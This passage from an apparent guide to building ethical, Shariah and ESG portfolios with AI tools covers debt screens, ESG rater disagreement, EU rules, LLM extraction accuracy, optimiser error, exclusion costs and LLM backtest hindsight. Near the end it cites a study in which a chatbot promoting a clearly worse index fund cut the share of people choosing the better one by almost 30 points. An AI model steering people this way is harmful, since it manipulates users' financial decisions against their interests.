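Even with perfect data, a company can pass one Shariah standard and fail another, like the software company in the earlier example. Islamic law forbids charging or paying interest, but most large companies have some interest-bearing debt, so Shariah screens allow a limited amount. Shariah Standard No. 21, from the Islamic finance standards body AAOIFI, has long set the limit at 30% of a company's market value. S&P's Shariah indexes have required companies' debt to be below 33% of their average market value over the previous 36 months.

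Suppose that software company has $3.1 billion of debt and a market value of $10 billion. Its debt is 31% of its market value, so it fails AAOIFI's test. If its market value has also averaged $10 billion over the past three years, it passes S&P's. For a Muslim client with $200,000 in an index where this company makes up 1%, the choice of standard determines whether the client owns $2,000 of it.

The averaging can matter as much as the limit. If the share price has risen steeply and the three-year average is only $8 billion, the debt is 39% of the average, and the company fails both tests. A company with $2.9 billion of debt and a market value of $10 billion passes AAOIFI's test at 29%, but if its shares drop by a tenth, the ratio rises to 32% and it fails, even though its debt hasn't changed. The three-year average would barely move in the first month, so S&P's result would stay the same.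 Averaging keeps the client from having to sell after every dip, but it also makes the screen slower to react when a company's value has fallen permanently.

MSCI's main Islamic indexes divide debt by total assets instead of market value, so if the company with $3.1 billion of debt had $15 billion of assets, its ratio would be 21%.

A file that contains only "debt ratio: 31%" can't show which standards the company meets. The firm needs to keep the debt, the figure it divided the debt by, the dates of both and the edition of the standard, since publishers sometimes revise their limits.

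### When ESG raters disagree

Rating a company takes much more judgement than calculating its debt ratio, and raters often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. Credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, have a correlation of about 0.99.

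Suppose two raters each sort the same companies into a better half and a worse half. If their scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means they put about 32% of the companies in different halves. With a correlation of 0.99, the share would be about 5%.

Berg and colleagues also worked out why the raters disagreed. They sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each rater combined its category scores into a final rating. Their simple formulas reproduced the original ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%, so they could then trace the disagreement to three causes:

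- Scope accounted for 38%. One rater might consider a company's lobbying, for example, while another leaves it out.
- Measurement accounted for 56%. Two raters might both assess how a company treats its workers, but one looks at staff turnover and the other counts lawsuits.
- Weight accounted for 6%. Two raters might agree that a company treats its workers well and lobbies too much, but disagree about which matters more.

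A service that lets clients set their own weights, such as 70% environmental and 30% social, therefore addresses the smallest source of disagreement among raters. If raters can't agree on how well a company treats its workers, giving that issue more weight doesn't help the client much.

Berg and colleagues also found that if a rater gave a company a high score in one category, it was more likely to give the company high scores in others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An analyst impressed by a company's climate plan may judge its factories more favorably, so the scores may be less independent than they look.

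Their main data are from 2014, but they got very similar results for 2017 without KLD, one of the raters. In the *Review of Finance* summary of the study, they write that raters seldom reach completely opposite verdicts but disagree enough to make it hard to tell leading companies from average ones. This is a particular problem for a tilt, which buys more of the apparent leaders, and an optimiser can magnify errors in the ratings.

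Newer research suggests the problem persists. Rudkin (2026), in *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies*, notes that MSCI's main rating gives better companies higher scores, while Sustainalytics measures risk that a company hasn't managed, so a higher score is worse. A program that assumes high scores are good would buy the companies that Sustainalytics considers riskiest. Rudkin also cites Choi and colleagues' finding that ESG funds bought more of a company's shares after a purely mechanical rating upgrade, even when the company's activities hadn't changed.

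Even scores from a single provider can differ. *Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026) compares two MSCI scores for the same companies, a weighted average and a version adjusted for industry, and finds only a weak relationship between them. The weighted average responds faster to new information, while the adjusted score mostly changes along with formal rating decisions. Both scores changed between consecutive observations only 4.93% of the time. Neither score is necessarily wrong, but a firm that claims to use "the MSCI score" has to specify which one.

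The choice of rater can also change which companies look hypocritical. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) compared how well 200 large European companies disclosed their climate impact with how much they emitted. Members of leading share indexes had a wider gap between talk and action when disclosure was measured with scores from CDP, a non-profit that grades companies' climate reporting, but not when it was measured with LSEG's environmental score. Companies that used more renewable energy had a narrower gap with either score. The study considered 421 possible models and covers only one year, so the individual results need confirmation.

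Forster, Keil and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing corporate sustainability with large language models* that among large European companies, those with higher MSCI ratings tended to have worse environmental performance, even after allowing for size. They suggest this is because the rating gives credit for managing risks and compares companies with others in the same industry. An oil producer that is better run than its competitors can therefore score well. The invented client, who wants "nothing that wrecks the climate", needs a screen based on what companies do rather than how they compare with others in their industry.

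Some emissions data are unreliable too. Beck and colleagues cite a comparison of seven data providers by Busch and colleagues. Correlations between providers were 0.93 to 0.99 for direct emissions, which come from a company's own factories and vehicles, but as low as 0.22 for emissions from suppliers and from customers using the products. Most of the damage from an oil company happens when customers burn its fuel, so this client has to rely on the less reliable data.

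These indirect emissions can also appear to rise when a company starts to measure them properly. Forster and colleagues found that the median total reported by European companies grew 5.6-fold between 2020 and 2023, mainly because they counted more kinds of emissions. A screen that compares reported totals could penalise the companies that report most fully. Excluding fossil fuel producers by what they extract would probably be simpler and more reliable.

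### What the EU now requires of raters

ESG raters in the European Union have had to follow *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) since 2 July 2026. It puts them under the supervision of the securities regulator ESMA. Its annex, as reproduced by Lexaris, requires them to publish the weights they give to environmental, social and governance matters, the topics they cover, and whether a rating is absolute or relative. They must also disclose any use of AI to collect data or rate companies, including its limitations and risks.

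The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/871* (2026) requires raters to explain any limits on how complete, recent and accurate their information is, and on their use of estimates and substitute figures. They must also tell users about potential shortcomings of the statistical models or algorithms behind their measures. A firm that buys ratings can use these disclosures to ask more precise questions, such as whether missing data counts for or against a company.

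Companies can also ask to see the data behind their own rating and point out factual errors, though they can't influence the method or the result. This should catch some old figures and mistaken identities. But a company has much more reason to report an error that lowers its rating than one that raises it, so corrections may raise ratings overall as well as make them more accurate.

The regulation doesn't require raters to use a common method, so they can continue to disagree. It also doesn't cover providers that sell data on emissions or controversies without turning them into ratings, although weapons and climate screens rely mainly on such data. If the data are wrong and someone accuses a financial product of greenwashing, the regulation's introduction holds the financial firm responsible.

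Firms that score companies themselves also need to check whether their scores count as ratings under the regulation. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, anything resembling a score or rank is likely to count. The regulation exempts regulated financial firms that build their own scores into their products, but they must disclose the method if they use the scores in marketing.

It is too early to tell whether ratings have improved. According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, medium and large raters had until 2 November 2026 to apply for authorisation, and those that gave notice can keep operating while ESMA decides. Small raters in the EU can follow lighter rules for three years. The Commission published its detailed disclosure rules only on 28 July, after the date they applied from, as Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources* notes.

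### How accurately LLMs read company reports

An LLM can read a company's reports directly instead of relying on a rater's summary. In the largest test here, Forster and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, to search the reports of 600 European companies from 2014 to 2023 for 501 indicators. Their system split each report into short passages, picked out those that seemed relevant to an indicator, and prompted the model for the figure and its unit. They instructed the model not to invent an answer if the figure wasn't there.

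The researchers compared the LLM's numbers with 212,713 values from LSEG and 210 extracted by hand. The LLM's numbers explained 91% of the variation in the LSEG values and 93% in the hand-extracted ones. These are good results, but when values range from tiny to enormous, a model can get a high score by getting their sizes roughly right. For a rule with a threshold, the size of the individual errors matters more.

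On the hand-extracted values, the average error was 21% of the range covered by the middle half of companies, with uncertainty from 8% to 37%. If the middle half of companies emit between 10,000 and 110,000 tonnes, the average error would be 21,000 tonnes, enough to put a company that emits 40,000 tonnes on the wrong side of a 50,000-tonne limit. A second measure, which gives more weight to large errors, was nearly twice as high at 39%, so a few large errors probably account for much of the average.

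Only 29% of the searches produced a number. In the rest, the company may not have reported the figure, or the system may have missed it. If the software treats "not found" as zero, this is another way a company can pass because its data is missing.

People also find this work hard. Forster and colleagues tried using trained students to extract the figures, but the students often confused definitions or units, so the researchers did it themselves, taking 15 to 20 minutes per value. In the study by Beck and colleagues, GPT-4 extracted the emissions first and two trained non-experts checked each report. The non-experts sent 56 of the 139 reports to specialists because they disagreed or were unsure, and two pairs of specialists then disagreed about 28 of those. Beck and colleagues don't give an overall error rate for GPT-4, but their results show that some "errors" depend on whose reading counts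 as correct.

Other tests were less encouraging. In *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports*, Schmoll and Jatowt (2025) tested LLMs on 190 corporate reports. The models were moderately good at identifying which activities on the EU's green list a company carried out, but failed at predicting the financial figures that went with them. A short summary of facts about the company often led to better answers than the full report. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, so a firm can't rely on it to choose which answers a person should check. *ESGBench* (2025) likewise found that a basic system had trouble with numbers such as emissions and with reading tables. Beck and colleagues found 80% of the emissions figures in tables.

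Screening for controversies is a different task because the model has to determine whether a news story describes a violation. *Aligning ESG Controversy Data with International Guidelines through Semi-Automatic Ontology Construction* (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small model, to match news to the principles of the UN Global Compact, a set of standards for responsible business. The table compares the model's answers with human labels for 200 samples.

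| Principle violated | Cases labelled by people | Cases the model found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect human rights | 66 | 25 | 4 | 78% |
| No forced labour | 14 | 4 | 3 | 94% |
| No child labour | 7 | 4 | 2 | 98% |
| Prevent environmental harm | 21 | 12 | 8 | 92% |

The model missed 10 of the 14 forced-labour cases despite its high accuracy. A program that always answered "no violation" would have scored 93%. When violations are rare, a firm that advertises "94% accuracy" gives almost no evidence that its screen works. It should report how many of the real violations the screen found and how many of its alarms were false.

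LLMs can also help produce ESG scores. *ESGLens* describes a system that predicts LSEG's scores from company reports. Even perfect predictions would reproduce LSEG's treatment of missing data, so matching a rater's score is not evidence that the score is right.

All of these tests used models that are now well behind the best, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But a better model can't find a figure that the company never published, or determine what the client would want when a definition is unclear.

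People don't need to check every company. At 20 minutes per check, checking one figure for each company in a 500-company index takes about 167 hours. Checking only the 30 companies closest to the limit takes 10 hours, and small errors are most likely to change the result for those companies. This won't catch an arms maker whose weapons revenue the model recorded as zero, so someone should also check a random sample of the companies that clearly pass. If a sample of 100 contains no arms makers, the firm can be about 95% confident that they make up no more than 3% of that group, though that might still be too many for a client who wrote "no weapons".

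### The Inspire case

*In the Matter of Inspire Investing, LLC* (2024), from the American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a firm that promised a stricter screen than it applied. Inspire Investing, an adviser in Idaho with about $2.5 billion under management, ran eight exchange-traded funds, as well as managed accounts for individual clients, under a strategy it called "biblically responsible investing".

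Inspire told investors that it would exclude companies with "any degree of participation" in 17 activities, including abortion procedures, alcohol, gambling, pornography, tobacco and several kinds of support for LGBT causes. It described its method as "objective" and "rules-based", and claimed to use software and data from leading providers. In a white paper, it presented its method as scientifically rigorous and older faith-based methods as too subjective.

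According to the SEC, a small team of employees actually did the research by hand. They mainly compared company names with the donor and sponsor lists of well-known national organisations that Inspire associated with the prohibited activities. They didn't usually research whether each company took part in those activities.

As a result, Inspire treated similar companies differently. It excluded some for donating to certain advocacy groups or sponsoring certain events, but its funds held several others that had supported the same or similar groups and events. Inspire could have found many of these cases in public information. It also had no written procedure for evaluating companies, so employees had no common standard for deciding what counted as a prohibited activity.

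The SEC found that Inspire misled clients and investors from at least 2019 to March 2024, and failed to follow its own criteria. Inspire settled in September 2024 without admitting or denying the findings. It accepted a censure, paid a $300,000 penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its screening, with a second review a year later. The SEC took into account that Inspire had cooperated and begun to change its disclosures and policies.

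People did the screening, so the case isn't evidence that AI makes such mistakes. An LLM could do some of the work better because it could read every company's own reports and announcements, which Inspire's staff didn't usually do. But if a firm asked an LLM to match names against the same donor lists, the results would have the same gaps and arrive much faster. A company that isn't on a list may still be involved, so treating its absence as proof of no involvement is another case of passing a company because data is missing.

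An automated firm could also repeat Inspire's mistake in its marketing. A promise to exclude companies with "any degree of participation" sets the limit at zero, and a firm can't verify from any source that a company with thousands of offices has never made a small donation to a particular cause. It could keep a narrower promise, such as "We exclude companies that appear on these lists, which we check every three months." Some clients would find that too weak, but they would know what they were buying.

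A reviewer can test for unequal treatment by picking pairs of companies that did the same thing, such as sponsoring the same event, and comparing the verdicts. If one is in the portfolio and the other isn't, the firm should be able to point to a written rule that explains the difference.

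## Setting the weights of the holdings

Once the software knows which companies the client will accept, it has to decide how much of the $200,000 to put into each one. The simplest method is to copy the index's proportions and spread the excluded companies' share over the rest. Programs that do more than this usually build on a method that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952, which balances expected return against risk. A values-based version adds a term for the client's ethics, and the program searches for the weights that make this total as large as possible:

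expected return − ½ × γ × variance + λ × values score

- Expected return is how much the portfolio should earn in a year above a risk-free asset, such as short-term government debt.
- Variance measures how widely returns swing around their average. It is the square of the volatility, or standard deviation.
- γ (gamma) is the client's risk aversion. Doubling it doubles the penalty for the same variance.
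- The values score adds up the companies' scores, each multiplied by its share of the portfolio. A company the client admires has a positive score, and one they dislike has a negative score.
- λ (lambda) is how much expected return the client would give up for one more point of values score.

Analysts can estimate return and variance from market data, though not very accurately. The values of γ, λ and the scores depend on what the client wants, and hardly any client could state them as numbers.

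### One fund and a safe account

The effect of each number is easiest to see when the client splits the money between one share fund and a risk-free asset. Let w be the proportion in the fund, μ the fund's expected excess return, σ its volatility and s its values score. The total to maximise is then wμ − ½γw²σ² + λws. The return and values terms grow in proportion to w, but the risk penalty grows with its square, so beyond some point another dollar in the fund does more harm than good. That point comes where the slope, μ + λs − γσ²w, is zero:

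w = (μ + λs) / (γσ²)

The table uses an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, so σ² is 0.04.

| Settings | Calculation | Weight in the fund | Amount in the fund | Loss if the fund falls 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 4, no values term | 0.05 / 0.16 | 31.25% | $62,500 | $25,000 |
| γ = 4, λs = 0.02 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 43.75% | $87,500 | $35,000 |
| γ misread as 2, no values term | 0.05 / 0.08 | 62.5% | $125,000 | $50,000 |

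With λs at 0.02, the program treats the fund as if it earned two percentage points more than it does. Because the client approves of the companies, they end up with $25,000 more in shares and could lose $10,000 more in a crash. A client who asked for a cleaner portfolio may not have wanted the extra risk.

Misreading γ does more damage. If the client's true risk aversion is 4, a 62.5% holding has an expected excess return of 3.125% and an equal risk penalty, so by their own standards the client would be no better off than with all $200,000 in the risk-free asset. Different AI models can recommend different levels of risk for the same client, so an error like this is quite possible.

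The way the program calculates the score determines whether the values term affects the amount in shares. *Responsible Investing* (Pedersen, Fitzgibbons and Pomorski, 2021) uses the average score of the risky holdings instead of the total. A fund has the same average score whether the client puts $1 or $200,000 into it, so in the one-fund case the values term doesn't change the weight, which stays at 31.25%. The average seems the better choice for a client who doesn't want big losses, because their ethics then affect which shares they own but not how much they invest in shares.

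### Screens, tilts and minimum scores

A tilt lets a high enough expected return outweigh the client's objection to a holding. If a fund of arms makers has a λs of −0.02, its weight falls only from 31.25% to 18.75%. At −0.05 its weight is zero, but the fund re-enters the portfolio if the program raises its forecast of the fund's return from 5% to 8%. Someone also has to choose λ, and a firm that uses the same λ for all its clients has decided for each of them how much expected return to give up for their principles.

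An exclusion screen assumes that no return could make up for holding an excluded company. Pedersen and colleagues model this by giving any portfolio that breaks the rule a values term of minus infinity. The screen applies regardless of its cost, so the client needs to know the cost before agreeing to the screen. A screen also ignores differences between companies on the same side of its threshold. With a 5% limit on weapons revenue, a company at 4.9% is as acceptable as one that has never made a weapon.

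A program can also require a minimum average score for the whole portfolio. This assumes that good companies make up for bad ones. Pedersen and colleagues give the example of two portfolios of three stocks, one with scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 and the other with three scores of 0.6. Both average 0.6 if the stocks are held in equal amounts. If the stock with 0.1 is an arms maker, the first portfolio has about $67,000 of this client's money in it and still meets a minimum of 0.6.

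Meeting a minimum score can also become more expensive without anyone deciding to pay more. If high-scoring shares become less attractive, a tilt buys fewer of them, while a minimum forces the program to keep them whatever their price. The scores may also change after the purchase, so *Sustainable Investment* (2026), which tests targets of 0.8 and 0.9 in portfolios rebalanced monthly, has good reason to measure the portfolios' later scores as well as setting targets.

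A client can also have more than one of these. For the invented client who wants "nothing that wrecks the climate", the portfolio could screen out fossil fuel producers and tilt the weights of the remaining companies, if the client agrees that those companies' effect on the climate is a matter of degree.

### How much return a greener portfolio gives up

Pedersen and colleagues describe the trade-off with the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's expected excess return divided by its volatility. The fund in the table has a Sharpe ratio of 0.25. They find the highest Sharpe ratio possible at each average ESG score, and these ratios form a hump-shaped curve when plotted against the score. An investor who cares only about money should choose the portfolio at the peak. One who also cares about ESG should move to the right of the peak, accepting a lower Sharpe ratio for a higher score. Pedersen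 and colleagues call this part of the curve the ESG-efficient frontier. For any portfolio below it, the investor could find another with a higher score, a higher Sharpe ratio or both.

The curve depends only on the companies, so a firm can calculate it once and let each client choose a point on it. Choosing a point is much easier for a client than choosing a value for λ.

The top of a hump is nearly flat, so the first steps towards a greener portfolio should cost little. Pedersen and colleagues tested this on companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with carbon data from 2009 to 2019. Moving two standard deviations greener than the best financial portfolio reduced the Sharpe ratio by about 3%, and moving four reduced it by about 10%. For a client with $200,000 in shares like those in the table, at the same volatility, that is equivalent to giving up about $300 or $1,000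 a year. (All three researchers worked for AQR, an investment manager.)

In their model, an investor's risk aversion, γ, also affects how ethical the portfolio is. The best point on the curve maximises the squared Sharpe ratio plus 2γ times the value the investor places on the ESG score. If the software reads γ as 2 instead of 4, it doubles the client's assumed appetite for risk and also halves the importance of ethics in the choice of shares.

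Pedersen and colleagues found that barring the companies that scored worst on a measure of governance lowered the score of the portfolio with the best Sharpe ratio. That portfolio scored 2.25 with no screen, 1.5 after they barred the worst 10% of companies, and 1 after they barred 20%. The score fell because investors in this test could sell borrowed shares in low-scoring companies and use the proceeds to buy more of the high-scoring ones, which a screen prevents. An ordinary client's account doesn't sell borrowed shares, so the result probably wouldn't carry over.

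### When many investors share the same values

The frontier takes expected returns as given, but investors' tastes can change them. Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2019), in *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium*, which appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2021, model a market where some investors enjoy owning green companies and dislike owning polluting ("brown") ones. They find that a company's expected excess return is

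βμₘ − (d/a)g

Here μₘ is the expected excess return of the whole market, β is the company's sensitivity to the market, g is its greenness (negative for a polluter), d is the average strength of investors' taste for green companies, and a is investors' risk aversion. The term after the minus sign is there because investors who like green companies bid up the price of those companies' shares, and a buyer who pays more for the same profits earns a lower return.

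Suppose the market's expected excess return is 5% and d/a is half a percentage point. A green company with g = 1 and average sensitivity would then return 4.5%, and a polluter with g = −1 would return 5.5%. A client who moved $10,000 from the polluter to the green company would give up $100 a year in expected return.

Only investors with a stronger than average taste for ethical holdings give up return compared with the market. If everyone's tastes were the same, prices would adjust until everyone was content to hold the ordinary market index. This adjustment also means that ethical investors give up less return than they would be willing to. In one calibration, investors willing to give up as much as four percentage points a year for their preferred portfolio never had to give up more than two.

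According to Pástor and colleagues' model, an investor who is indifferent to ESG should hold more brown companies than the index does, because other investors' distaste for them has lowered their share prices. A firm shouldn't make this adjustment automatically, because a client who asks it to ignore ethics probably isn't asking for more coal companies than the index holds.

Green shares can still beat brown ones for years if investors' or customers' tastes become greener than the market expected. A shift in investors' tastes also lowers future returns on green shares, because buyers now pay more for them. A client who sees that green shares have done well could easily make the mistake of assuming they will keep doing so.

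Economists disagree about whether green shares must have lower expected returns. In the model of Pedersen and colleagues, companies with high ESG scores can earn higher returns if the scores predict profits and enough investors ignore them. Avramov, Lioui and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic ESG Equilibrium*, add the risk that demand for sustainable investments will change. Green companies are more exposed to that risk, which raises their expected returns, while investors' enjoyment of owning them lowers those returns. An adviser therefore can't honestly promise that ethical investing will raise a client's returns, or say exactly how much it will reduce them.

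### Why the best scores are too good to be true

Optimisers are also very sensitive to errors in their inputs. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) argued that their major problem is that they tend to maximise the effects of these errors, and that without limits they can do worse than putting the same amount into every share.

Two aerospace companies, for example, might have shares with a correlation of 0.9, each with an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%. If γ is 4, the optimiser puts about $32,900 of the client's money into each. If an analyst then raises the return forecast for one company to 5.5%, the optimiser puts about $65,800 into that company and $3,300 into the other. An error of half a percentage point in λs would have the same effect, so a small mistake in a values score can double a holding.

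The investment analyst Mark Kritzman called this criticism hype, as Michaud (2019) recounts in *Comment on: Kritzman*. He argued that large mistakes in the weights mainly occur between investments that are close substitutes, where they hardly affect the portfolio's return. This is a fair defence if the client cares only about money. But if one of the aerospace companies makes missiles and the other makes airliners, a pacifist would care a great deal about how much of each the portfolio holds, even though they are close substitutes financially.

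Errors also matter when a program simply buys the companies with the highest scores. Suppose that companies' true scores follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a rater's errors follow the same distribution but are independent of the true scores. The measured score is the true score plus the error, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The top tenth of any bell curve averages about 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the top tenth of companies by measured score have an average measured score of 1.755 × √2, or about 2.48.

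True scores and errors vary equally, so on average half of a company's high measured score is real and half is error. The true average of the top tenth is therefore only 1.24, and one in twenty of these companies is worse than the average company in the index. These assumptions aren't extreme, since two raters with this much error would have a correlation of 0.5. Berg and colleagues found an average of 0.54 among real ESG raters, although some of that disagreement comes from measuring different things.

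This is one form of Goodhart's law, popularly understood to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The rater's errors average zero across the whole index but 1.24 among the companies that the program picks for their high scores. This happens even if nobody cheats, though companies can make it worse by learning what a rater rewards and publishing, say, a human rights policy that changes nothing in their factories.

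Several remedies help:

- Shrinking the scores moves each one towards the average according to how unreliable it is. In this example, the program would halve every score, so 2.48 becomes 1.24. If λ is 0.01, this reduces the holding in the one-fund case from about 46.8% to 39%, or by $15,500. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, but shrinking the less reliable ones more can keep a company with guessed data from coming top.
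- Averaging raters cancels some of the errors. With two raters whose errors are independent, the true average of the top tenth rises from 1.24 to 1.43, and with four it rises to 1.57. A perfect rater would reach 1.75. The gain is smaller if the raters all rely on the same faulty company report.
- Position limits reduce the damage from any one mistake. With a 5% limit, the optimiser would put $10,000 into each aerospace company, with or without the half-point error.

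Similar methods exist for the financial inputs. Cornuéjols, Elçi and Köppe (2022) study robust optimisation, which treats each expected return as a range and selects weights intended to perform well across it. Mynbayeva, Lamb and Zhao (2021) find that shrinking the estimates of how shares move together improves performance.

None of this helps if the score measures the wrong thing. Averaging six ESG ratings won't show which companies make weapons, so for this client the firm should average estimates of weapons revenue instead.

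### Side effects the client may not expect

A client who bars oil producers is also betting against a rise in the oil price. If oil companies make up 4% of the index and beat the other companies by 50 percentage points in a year, the client's shares lag the index by two points, or $4,000 on $200,000. A ban on arms makers will tend to hurt returns when governments rearm. The client may accept these risks but should hear about them beforehand.

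The account becomes more concentrated as the client excludes more companies. Suppose the client bars arms makers (2% of the index), fossil fuel producers (4%) and heavy users of fossil fuels (5%). A technology company that was 7% of the index becomes 7.9% of the account, a modest increase of about $1,700. A broader rule could have a much larger effect.

Tracking error summarizes these differences in a single figure. For a simple screen, it equals the excluded companies' weight in the index multiplied by the volatility of the gap between their returns and those of the remaining companies. If that gap has a volatility of 20%, excluding 2% of the index produces a tracking error of 0.4 percentage points, or $800. Excluding 11%, with a gap volatility of 15%, produces 1.65 points, or $3,300. The account's return would differ from the index's by more than this in about one year in three. For comparison,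 Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, has a limit of 1.25 points on its expected deviation from its benchmark.

Taxes can cost more than the screen. If the client already owns $20,000 of an arms maker's shares, bought for $8,000, selling them in a taxable account realises a $12,000 gain. At a 15% rate, the tax is $1,800. Spreading the sale over several years might lower the bill, but the client would hold some of the shares for longer, so the client should decide.

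Tilts also need more trading than screens, because scores change more often than a company's line of business. *Market-Implied Sustainability* (2025) assumes that each trade costs 0.15% of its value. At that rate, a tilt that sold $20,000 of holdings and bought $20,000 of replacements every quarter would cost $240 a year, before any tax.

### What exclusions have cost in practice

Norway's fund has one of the longest records of how exclusions affect returns. Its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, reports that ethical exclusions have reduced the return on the fund's share benchmark by 0.03 percentage points a year since 2006, or 2.42 points in total. The annual reduction equals $60 on a $200,000 portfolio. Exclusions based on companies' products lowered the return by 0.04 points a year, mainly because of weapons but also tobacco. Exclusions based on companies' conduct raised it by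 0.01 points a year, particularly those for severe environmental damage.

These figures are small because a narrow screen removes only a small part of the index. If arms makers are 2% of the index and beat other companies by three percentage points every year, leaving them out lowers the client's return by 0.06 points, or $120 a year. They would have to outperform by 50 points every year to lower it by a full point. A broad screen that removes 11% of the index would cost $660 a year with the same three-point gap.

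We can't tell from the Norwegian figures what this client would pay. The fund's weapons rule covers only particular kinds, such as nuclear arms and cluster munitions, though several of the largest defence companies fall under it. The results also depend on the period, and a huge fund trades more cheaply than a private investor. For Norway, even a few hundredths of a percentage point comes to billions of kroner a year. In October 2026, a state commission drew furious criticism by proposing that the fund invest in some companies tied to nuclear weapons, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026).

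For a narrow screen, the fee is probably a bigger concern than the lost return. Public's Generated Assets costs this client $600 a year more than Public's direct indexing account. That difference is ten times what Norway's exclusions would cost in lost return on the same amount.

### Why a good backtest is weak evidence

A backtest calculates how a portfolio would have performed in the past. Tools that build portfolios from prompts often show one straight away, and a result well above the index is persuasive. But an LLM trained on text up to 2025 has been trained on information about which companies did well before then. If a client asks it for "companies that will profit from clean energy" and tests the list from 2020, the model can use that information to pick companies that did well after 2020.

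Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tested five LLM trading systems, all using GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared six months in 2021 with six months in 2024. The market rose by about 13% in both periods, but the systems' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later one. This comparison can't establish that memorization caused the whole drop, since different companies may have led the market in each period. But when the researchers altered the prices, news and other data for earlier dates, 69% to 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same, which suggests that the systems relied heavily on memorized data.

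*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4o recalled closing levels of the S&P 500 with less than 1% error for dates in its training data, but made far larger errors for later dates. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which telling a model to ignore what happened next didn't solve the problem of hindsight. In one of those studies, all six models from 2026 showed hindsight when they could see the date.

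Ren and colleagues also describe a comparison with a model trained only on text available at the time, which implied that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent ability to predict returns was real and not due to hindsight. But a client looking at one backtest can't tell how much of it to believe.

This is less of a problem when ordinary code applies a fixed screen, because the model doesn't choose the winners. The test can still have survivorship bias if it uses today's list of companies, which leaves out those that went bankrupt. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites work showing that much of LLMs' apparent advantage over the market disappears after correcting for survivorship and hindsight.

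Clients can also fool themselves by rewriting the prompt until the chart looks good. Suppose they try 20 versions with no real advantage, each with a tracking error of 10 percentage points. If the results are independent, the best version will beat the index by about 19 points over a one-year test through luck alone. The same effect inflates the scores of the top tenth of companies. *Market-Implied Sustainability* uses a fairer test by comparing each sustainable portfolio with 200 that overweight and underweight randomly chosen companies. If a tilt does no better than most of these random portfolios, its record is no reason to choose it.

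*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) suggests recording AI systems' choices now and checking later how they performed, instead of testing them on past data. Results from periods after the models' training are less impressive than the backtests. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) followed portfolios of large Spanish companies from April 2025 to January 2026. Simple prompts beat the index by 0.35% a month, which could easily be chance, though more structured prompts did better. In *MemTrial* (2026), portfolios built with five of six LLMs trailed equal weights by 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points a month after the models' training ended, adjusted for risk. The sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, did slightly better than equal weights over eight months. *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction* (2025) found that LLMs set the best weights in some industries, while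 equal or optimised weights did better in others.

However, waiting for real results can take much longer than the 20 years the invented client plans to invest. If a portfolio truly beats the index by one percentage point a year with a tracking error of four points, it takes about 64 years of returns to separate skill from luck with the usual 95% confidence.

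## Testing the portfolio and keeping it in line with the client's wishes

A firm can find out in a day or two whether a portfolio matches what the client asked for, whereas it could need decades of returns to show that its portfolios beat the market. It needs several checks because each one misses some errors. The table lists seven, in the order a firm should do them.

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
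|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the rules to the client, naming borderline companies | A rule that doesn't mean what the client meant | Wrong facts about a company, and objections the client hasn't thought of |
| 2. Reword the request and compare the holdings | Holdings that depend on phrasing | A misreading that every wording produces |
| 3. Repeat the same request | Random variation between runs | A mistake the system makes every time |
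| 4. Try a second model | A judgement peculiar to one model | Bad data or assumptions that both models share |
| 5. Change one preference | A wish the system ignores, or one that affects unrelated holdings | Mistakes that were there before the change and stay there |
| 6. Plant companies whose correct treatment is known | Offenders that get through, and harmless companies that don't | Kinds of company nobody thought to plant |
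| 7. Trace every holding to a rule and a dated source | Invented, outdated or missing facts | A well-documented rule that the client never wanted |

### How to run the checks

Restating the rules comes first because only the client can say whether they are right. For the invented client, the firm could write: "We will leave out companies that earn more than 5% of their revenue from weapons. This removes a jet-engine maker at 15%, but keeps a cloud computing firm at 1% and a shop that earns 0.5% from rifles. Do you agree?" The most useful companies to name are those closest to the limit on either side and, among those, the largest holdings. The client's yes doesn't prove the rules are right, since people are poor at spotting bad advice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports that a chatbot promoting the clearly worse of two index funds cut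 the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points.

The firm checks the effect of wording by writing several versions of the request that mean the same thing, such as "Keep me out of arms makers and anything that does serious damage to the climate", and comparing the resulting portfolios. It can also ask which companies this client should refuse to own, rather than which to buy. Repeating the original prompt shows how much of the difference is random. If two identical prompts produce portfolios that differ by 10% of the money, a 12% difference between two wordings is only weak evidence that the wording mattered.

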